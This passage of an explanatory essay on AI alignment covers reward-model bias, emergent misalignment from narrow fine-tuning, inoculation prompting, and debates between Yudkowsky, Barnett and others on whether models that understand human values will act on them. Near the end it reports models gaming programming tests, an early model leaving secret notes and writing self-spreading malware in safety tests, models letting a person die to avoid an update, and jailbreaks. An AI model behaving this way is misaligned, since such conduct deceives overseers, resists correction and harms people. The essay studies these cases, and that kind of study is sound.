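For example, if $h=(3,1)$ and $p=(1,0)$, the new list is $(0,1)$, and the first number can no longer affect the score. The method reduced the biases for length, doubt and answer order without significantly lowering accuracy on a general test. It was not enough to correct sycophancy or a preference for the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues suggest that these two biases are too closely tied to context for a single direction to capture.

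Even a successful correction may have side effects. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on the scores of one of the same reward models, with four runs for each setting. In some settings they subtracted 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens, the short pieces of text that a language model produces. The answers became shorter, as intended. They also became more confident, and less accurate on open factual questions, although accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their starting levels, so the penalty caused the change.

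Lamparth and colleagues conclude that once length no longer raised the score, training led the model to another way of scoring well. That fits the reward models' bias against expressions of doubt. But expressing doubt takes words, so a penalty on length would discourage it even if the reward model had no such bias, and a very short answer leaves less room for working out a fact. The experiment shows that the penalty had a harmful side effect more clearly than it shows why.

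They also prove that a fixed collection of test answers can fail to show whether a correction worked, much like the held-out test in the tank story. A correction that works, one that shifts the bias to another feature, and one that goes too far and makes answers worse can all get identical scores, even if the testers know the true quality of every answer. The difference appears only in the answers that a language model writes after training on the corrected reward, and those answers may be unlike any in the collection. None of the 30 published corrections they examined came with the evidence needed to show that it had removed a bias rather than moved it. They recommend checking length, confidence and sycophancy together in the trained model's own answers.

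### Narrow training and broad change

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of new examples. In 2025 researchers reported that fine-tuning a language model on one narrow kind of bad example, such as insecure code, could make it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They called this emergent misalignment.

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) gives a recent example, in which Llama-3.3-70B, a fairly large open model, was fine-tuned on risky financial advice. After this, 40.7% of its answers to general questions counted as misaligned, up from 0%, and its score on an honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

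These models were trained on bad behaviour, so they don't show that good examples teach bad goals. They do show that examples can be ambiguous. A dataset of only reckless financial advice fits both "give reckless financial advice" and "give harmful advice about everything", and the models learned something closer to the broader rule. The researchers chose the examples deliberately, so the labels weren't mistaken, and the training used no reward that could have been flawed.

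Which rule a model learns seems to depend on what it had learned earlier. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal response to a test question before fine-tuning helped to predict how badly it would answer that question afterwards. They also tried different training schedules to find a version of the model that fitted the narrow examples equally well but behaved better elsewhere, and found no strong case of one. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) similarly attributes the change to patterns that represent a kind of character and that exist in the model before fine-tuning. If so, the inductive bias comes from both the design of the network and the text the model first learned from.

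Researchers disagree about how often this happens. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reviews earlier work that found the effect in several families and sizes of model, even when fine-tuning adjusted only a tiny addition to the network. But *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that Schreiber and Goldstein tried to reproduce the effect in 12 open models and found misalignment that was consistent across random seeds in only two. The effect was concentrated in the largest sizes. These findings are compatible, since a model can show the effect in one training run and not in the next.

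*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also produced the effect but found it very sensitive to minor details of the training data. A handful of good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once, but this depended largely on the length of the responses in the training data. When the researchers made the responses similar in length and kept their content, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery.

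Misalignment is also hard to measure. Another language model usually judges the answers, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites evidence that the same answers can get substantially different misalignment scores when the judge or the cut-off changes. Fine-tuning can also damage a model, and a confused answer may be counted as harmful. The paper therefore compares each harmful set of examples with a matched harmless one and reports the model's general ability alongside eight kinds of bad behaviour. Without such a comparison, a figure like 40.7% is good evidence that a model changed but weaker evidence that it acquired anything like a harmful goal.

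### Changing the stated reason

The same insecure code, handed over without a warning, might come from someone who is malicious, careless, or preparing a lesson on computer security. If emergent misalignment comes from this ambiguity, stating a reason for the bad examples should change what a model learns from them.

*Inoculation Prompting* (2025) tested this idea. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned models on insecure code, but began every training example with the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant." When tested without that instruction, the models very rarely gave misaligned answers, whether they were given no instruction or one asking for a helpful, honest and harmless assistant. Only the stated context of the code had changed, so this is some of the best evidence that the examples alone did not determine what the models learned.

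One likely explanation is that the instruction leaves the model less to learn. Suppose that a model gives a harmful answer a probability of 1% without the instruction and 50% with it. The loss, $-\log p$, is then 4.6 without the instruction and 0.7 with it, so training with the instruction pushes the model much less towards being harmful in general. This resembles gradient starvation. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) cites a finding by Wichers and colleagues that fits this explanation, which is that instructions worked better if they were already better at producing the behaviour. The paper also found that many instructions don't produce the behaviour well, possibly because the original model refuses. It had to test ten wordings before settling on "Play the role of a villainous and wicked advisor."

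Inoculation deliberately gives the model a shortcut. Every harmful example comes with a cue, in the hope that the model will connect the harm with the cue instead of with its own normal behaviour. As with any shortcut, the model's later behaviour depends on where the cue appears. The inoculated models easily became misaligned again when told "You are evil." Even "You write secure code" had this effect to some degree, presumably because every training example had also contained code.

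*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) investigated which instructions bring the behaviour back. In Qwen2.5 models, the best predictor was how closely the model's internal state after reading an instruction resembled its state during inoculated training. Similarity in wording or meaning was a weaker predictor. The study covered two behaviours and two model sizes, and it doesn't show that similar internal states cause the behaviour to return. If the result holds more widely, someone checking a model can't find all the risky instructions by listing ones that sound like the original.

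Other researchers have found similar limits. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that in Wichers and colleagues' experiments, which didn't involve emergent misalignment, inoculation made two of six models more willing to carry out explicit requests for the behaviour it was supposed to prevent. The paper also describes a study by Dubiński and colleagues of three remedies that developers use. All three made misaligned answers less common, but the misalignment that remained appeared only in certain contexts, including after harmless instructions, so a test that used only ordinary questions could have missed it.

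## Do language models that understand human values refute the argument?

Yudkowsky imagined an AI that counts molecular smiley faces as smiles. Many years later, Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, put the case to a language model and reported in a comment on the 2008 essay that the model did not make this mistake. Turner thought the essay had been too pessimistic about the inductive biases of neural networks. He thought it implicitly relied on the counting argument that an AI will probably learn a wrong concept because most of the concepts that fit the examples are wrong.

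Yudkowsky and his colleagues reply that they always expected a powerful AI to understand what people want, and that the difficulty is making it care.

### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett set out a fuller version of the objection in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). He addressed it to Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies how to make advanced AI safe.

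Barnett discusses what MIRI called the value identification problem. To solve it, designers need a function that assigns any outcome a value close to the one people would give it. An AI that understands human values is not enough, because it could lie about them or say nothing. Designers could consult the function and, in principle, connect it to a program that searches for the outcome with the highest value.

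Barnett argued that GPT-4, the language model OpenAI released in 2023, was well on the way to providing this function. It gave reasonable answers to ethical questions and generally did what people meant instead of what they literally said. He expected later models to tell good outcomes from bad ones about as reliably as an ordinary person. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes.

Barnett quoted MIRI's older writings to show that it had expected this to be hard. In one of Yudkowsky's essays, someone wishes for their mother to be further from the centre of a burning building, and a genie throws her out of it. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he described the scene in Disney's *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. He called this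 a "pretty realistic" fictional depiction of AI. Barnett didn't expect language models to fail dramatically at such a task.

### Knowing and caring

Soares, whom Barnett quotes in a footnote, remembered people saying that an AI could read Wikipedia and observe some humans, but that "the hard bit is in making it care". He didn't recall them arguing that an AI would find human values foreign.

In his reply to Barnett, Yudkowsky distinguished what an AI can predict from what it prefers. He wrote that he had never doubted a superintelligence could predict human judgements. He argued that the complexity of human values matters because designers must get all of that detail into the AI's preferences, and they have no reliable way to put anything there. He compared better prediction to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would improve a part that was never the obstacle.

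Barnett answered that this missed his point, which was about a function people can consult. If a model can output judgments of what is good, designers no longer have to write human values down. They can use a very short instruction, "do what this model calls good". One critic objected that "phone a stranger and ask what is good" is just as short, and nobody thinks it would make a superintelligence safe. The comparison is a little unfair, because a model built into the AI could perhaps read a million plans and follow the reasoning behind them, which a stranger could not do.

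A better objection is that more knowledge makes every goal easier to specify, including the wrong ones. Suppose the intended goal takes 30 bits to describe and some unintended goal takes 20, and that each additional bit in a goal's description halves the chance that training will produce that goal. The unintended goal is then $2^{10}$, or about 1,000, times as likely. If the AI learns more about the world and the descriptions shrink to 15 and 5 bits, the ratio is still $2^{10}$. Barnett's evidence would imply a lower ratio only if better knowledge shortened the description of the intended goal by more than it shortened the descriptions of unintended ones. That might be true, but a model's answers to ethical questions aren't evidence of it.

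Barnett's point about timing is stronger. Designers have to shape an AI's goals while it is still weak enough to correct, so it matters whether it understands people by then. Bensinger acknowledged that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would use language as well as GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match humans at science. In 2010, Yudkowsky had applauded a remark that controlling Earth's destiny is "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English". Anyone who believed that would have expected AI to understand people too late for it to help. Language models reached that understanding early, so designers can now use one model's understanding to train or check another.

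### What the 2008 essay says

*Magical Categories* contains some support for each side. In it, Yudkowsky wrote that a novice thinks the problem is coercing an AI to do what people want instead of following its own desires. He continued, "But the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication" ("Friendly AI" was his name for AI that is safe and good for people). People had to communicate the boundary of a category such as "good", which he thought no training data could fully convey during the AI's "childhood". This is a claim about what an AI would learn, and it is hard to read as a claim only about what the AI would care about.

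He also mocked the idea of training a neural network to play chess by showing it winning and losing sequences of moves. That passage is now dated because neural networks are central to the strongest chess programs, although winning at chess is much easier to define than "good".

However, the essay also describes a case in which the designers convey the concept of a smile perfectly and the AI still does something horrible with it. The essay doesn't separate knowing what people value from caring about it as neatly as Yudkowsky later did, because in Hibbard's proposal the recogniser supplies the reward. The grown AI might fully understand that people meant something else and still have no reason to replace the recogniser.

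Yudkowsky can fairly say that he never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, but Barnett has a fair point that the essay treats teaching the concept to a young AI as a central difficulty, and that language models have made this look easier than it did in 2008.

### What counting can and cannot show

Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, attacked a different counting argument from the one Turner saw in Yudkowsky's essay. Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk, had discussed the possibility of scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training so that it can gain power later. The argument is that a great many goals would give an AI a reason to scheme, while an honest AI needs fairly specific ones, so other things equal, training should produce a schemer.

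Belrose and Pope replied with an argument of the same form about a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible problems and 19,999 possible answers to each. The network trained on 992 problems, so the number of rules that fit its training data is

$$19{,}999^{\,100{,}000{,}000-992} \approx 2.75\times 10^{430{,}096{,}561}.$$

Those rules can give any answer to the other problems, so one chosen at random would get only about 0.005% of those problems right. From this count, we would expect the network to fail on new problems, but such networks do learn to add.

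Belrose and Pope cite an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues in which networks could represent the bad rules, but ordinary training by gradient descent did not lead to them. By rewarding networks for failure on held-out examples, the experimenters found weights that were almost perfect in training but scored below 53% on the test, where guessing gives 50%. Some of these weights were close to the ones that ordinary training found, which scored 98.5%.

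The result of counting also depends on what one counts. *counting arguments in ai safety*, an online post, illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox. The puzzle is to find the probability that a random straight line drawn across a circle is longer than a side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

| How one picks the line | Chance that it is longer |
|---|---|
| Choose its two ends at random on the circle | 1/3 |
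| Choose a random distance from the centre, along a random radius | 1/2 |
| Choose its midpoint at random inside the circle | 1/4 |

Each method treats all the possibilities as equally likely, but a "random" line has no definite meaning until someone says how it is produced. Similarly, the share of possible AIs with good goals depends on whether one counts goals, programs or settings of the weights, and training doesn't sample evenly from any of them. In the post's comparison with biology, hardly any of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as clever as a mouse would produce one with legs, but evolution produced legs anyway.

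Readers of the post defended counting as a starting point. One argued that good goals would be rare under almost any way of counting, unless the method favored them by design. The author accepted that counts are some evidence, but thought they should carry less weight the less they resemble real training. That seems right, and it is milder than the conclusion in Belrose and Pope's title. Turner quotes their work at length in the memo *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* and agrees that the argument for scheming provides roughly no evidence.

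None of this weakens Yudkowsky's essay much. He counted concepts to show that examples can't determine which one a network learns without an inductive bias, and the addition network confirms this, since only its bias can explain its success. But the essay lacks evidence about which concepts the bias favors.

The addition example is also limited, because the held-out problems come from the same source as the training set. The network's success refutes the prediction that networks will merely memorise, but the tank network also passed a held-out test. Belrose and Pope mention research by John Miller and colleagues in which training performance predicted test performance well even when the two sets of data looked fairly different. But the pneumonia and radar networks fitted their training data well and still learned cues that failed elsewhere. The bias of neural networks is much better than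 counting suggests, though it sometimes favours the wrong rule.

### Do models have the concept?

There is good evidence that language models represent ordinary moral concepts. They can explain why an outcome is bad in plain words that anyone can check, and they can apply the explanation to a case someone has just made up. A classifier that had learned only the shape of a smile couldn't do either of these things.

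Turner's test is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because the case was probably not new to the model. By the time he ran the test, Yudkowsky's essay and a great deal of discussion of molecular smiley faces had been online for years, so the model's training text probably included the example together with the right answer.

Agreement with people is also an imperfect measure. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* quotes Yudkowsky's point, from his later list of reasons to expect disaster, that human raters make systematic, predictable errors. A model that predicts their ratings perfectly has learned the errors along with the preferences. The reward models that favoured confident or flattering answers may have learned such errors.

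### Does the concept govern what they do?

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book about the dangers of superintelligence, in 2025. In an online supplement, If Anyone Builds It's *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, they distinguish an AI that deeply wants to help from one with stranger motives that happen to produce helpful behaviour under typical conditions. Both would behave well in ordinary use, so ordinary good behaviour can't show which one a developer has built, for the same reason that the tank network's test score couldn't show which rule it had learned. They therefore look at unusual cases:

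- Chatbots have encouraged some users' delusions in long conversations, although the same models readily explain that doing so is harmful and unethical.
- Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model released in 2025, sometimes passed programming tests by returning the expected answers instead of solving the problem. One user reported that it apologised when caught and then did it again.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4 left itself secret notes and tried to write self-spreading malicious software during safety tests. Anthropic said that the released version behaved roughly like other models on the market.
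- In a hypothetical scenario that Anthropic constructed, nine out of ten models, from several developers, chose to let a person die, or at least acted out that choice, to avoid an update.

The chatbots that encouraged delusions are the most relevant example, because they show a model acting against a standard it can state. Yudkowsky and Soares admit they can't explain this behavior. The model may in some sense lose track of what it knows after several hours of conversation, or it may be pursuing something else, such as a particular kind of user satisfaction. The constructed scenarios are weaker evidence, since a model may treat them as fiction. The supplement also doesn't report how often these behaviors occur in ordinary use, so the list can't show how reliable the models usually are.

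These cases count against the view that a model which knows what is right will do it, but they don't establish the book's stronger theory. In another part of the online supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that many sets of motives would lead an AI to do well in training. For example, an AI that learns to paint a barn red might come to like smooth arm movements, bright colours or approving looks. Their main parallel is evolution, which selected people for having descendants but left most of them uninterested in donating to sperm and egg banks. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett and two co-authors complain that the book offers no theory that data could prove wrong. The complaint has some force here, because almost any odd behaviour would fit "strange motives", and many of these cases would also fit "good motives, patchily trained".

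Belrose and Pope doubt that an AI has a hidden motive to find. They see talk of an AI's goals as a way of summarising its behaviour. They discuss the philosopher Jerry Fodor's puzzle about whether a frog that snaps at flies is aiming at flies or at small black dots. Where nearly all the dots are flies, both descriptions fit, and Belrose and Pope think it is enough for the frog to behave correctly in the situations it is likely to meet. But if someone flicks black pellets past the frog, the two descriptions predict different behaviour. A powerful AI may also change the situations that it and everyone else will meet, so correct behaviour in likely situations is less reassuring for an AI than for a frog.

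### Does the concept survive a hard search?

Barnett thinks it is unreasonable to demand that an AI judge outcomes better than a human does. Human-level judgment is a fair standard for a model that answers questions or carries out modest requests, but it may be too low for a system that searches through a huge number of plans and picks the one with the highest score.

Suppose a model judges plans as people would in all but one case in a million, but gives that exceptional plan a higher score than any good one. If the system considers $N$ randomly generated plans, the chance that it chooses a mistake is

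$$1-(1-10^{-6})^N.$$

| Plans considered | Chance that the winner is a mistake |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1,000,000 | 63% |
| 10,000,000 | 99.995% |

Someone who checked the judge on 1,000 random plans would almost certainly find no errors. A real judge's errors might be milder, and a system can limit how widely it searches, so the table shows only how a very accurate concept could fail.

Belrose and Pope describe a similar failure while arguing that scheming is unlikely. They imagine a hospital planning system that generates many plans for an operation and chooses the one least likely to lead to a malpractice lawsuit. With enough plans, they expect it to choose something like telling the staff to keep cleaning the operating room and never operate. They find this reassuring because the plan is silly, whereas a schemer's plan would be cunning. But the patient still doesn't get the operation,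 and the plan exploits a flaw in the system's learned concept of a safe plan.

People can also search for a model's weak points. Yudkowsky and Soares note that skilled users often find, within hours of a model's release, a "jailbreak", a text that makes the model ignore its rules. Jailbreaks are direct evidence that trained restraints can fail on inputs chosen to defeat them, even if those restraints hold in nearly all ordinary conversations.

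Leaving out a single human value could also matter. Yudkowsky and Soares warn in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, from *If Anyone Builds It*, that a superintelligence with every human value except a liking for novelty might not bring about a good future. No experiment has tested anything like this.

Carlsmith's *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that the motives that matter most for safety are motives to refuse "rogue" actions. An AI with such motives would not need to share people's long-term aims, or even think in especially human concepts, as long as it behaved safely whenever it actually had a dangerous option. This avoids the need for a concept of "good" that stays accurate when the AI maximises it. The AI must still recognise a rogue action in an unfamiliar situation, so the problem of category boundaries remains, although this category is probably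 easier to convey.

### Training on written principles

Developers no longer rely on labelled examples alone. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using a written principle, and rewrites it. The developers then train the model on the rewritten answers. In a later stage, a model uses the principles to choose the better answer from each pair, and the developers train a reward model on those choices. People write the principles, but they don't have to label each harmful answer.

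OpenAI described a related method, deliberative alignment, in 2024. A model receives a request with the relevant safety rules and reasons about the rules before it answers. Another model, which also has the rules, selects good examples. The developers then train the model on the selected requests, reasoning and answers, leaving out the rules so that it learns to recall and apply them itself. Anthropic's 2026 constitution for its Claude models puts more weight on explaining why Anthropic wants Claude to behave in certain ways. It mostly favours judgement over fixed rules, but includes a few absolute prohibitions.

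A written principle can supply information that examples lack. The army that wanted a tank detector and the army that wanted a weather detector had identical photographs and labels, but the sentence "find tanks, whatever the weather" would have specified which detector to build. Experiments on inoculation prompting provide some support, since adding one sentence changed what models learned from the same insecure code. Reasons can also apply to cases that the examples don't cover. Pictures from ancient Greece contain no information about life support, but an explanation of why a patient's own wishes matter has some bearing on it.

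However, the sentence helps only a learner that already knows what "tank" and "weather" mean, and a language model learned those meanings by induction from other people's text. Developers then use a finite number of cases to train it to apply the principle. A model that follows the principle and one that has learned what satisfies the grader could do equally well on all of them. Language models therefore still rely heavily on induction, although they start from a far better position than the tank network did. A model may also fail to apply the principle, as when Gemma's choices favoured sycophancy despite the constitution they were meant to follow.

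Yudkowsky anticipated part of this in 2008. He wrote that a solution would have to go beyond both labelled examples and "human-generated intensional definitions" (statements of what makes something a member of a category), because people would need real moral arguments to settle the borderline cases. A document full of reasons is more useful in such cases than a definition, because a model can weigh the reasons afresh. But in a dispute like the one over Terri Schiavo, respect for life and respect for a patient's wishes may conflict. Whoever writes the document must then decide which matters more or leave the decision to the model.
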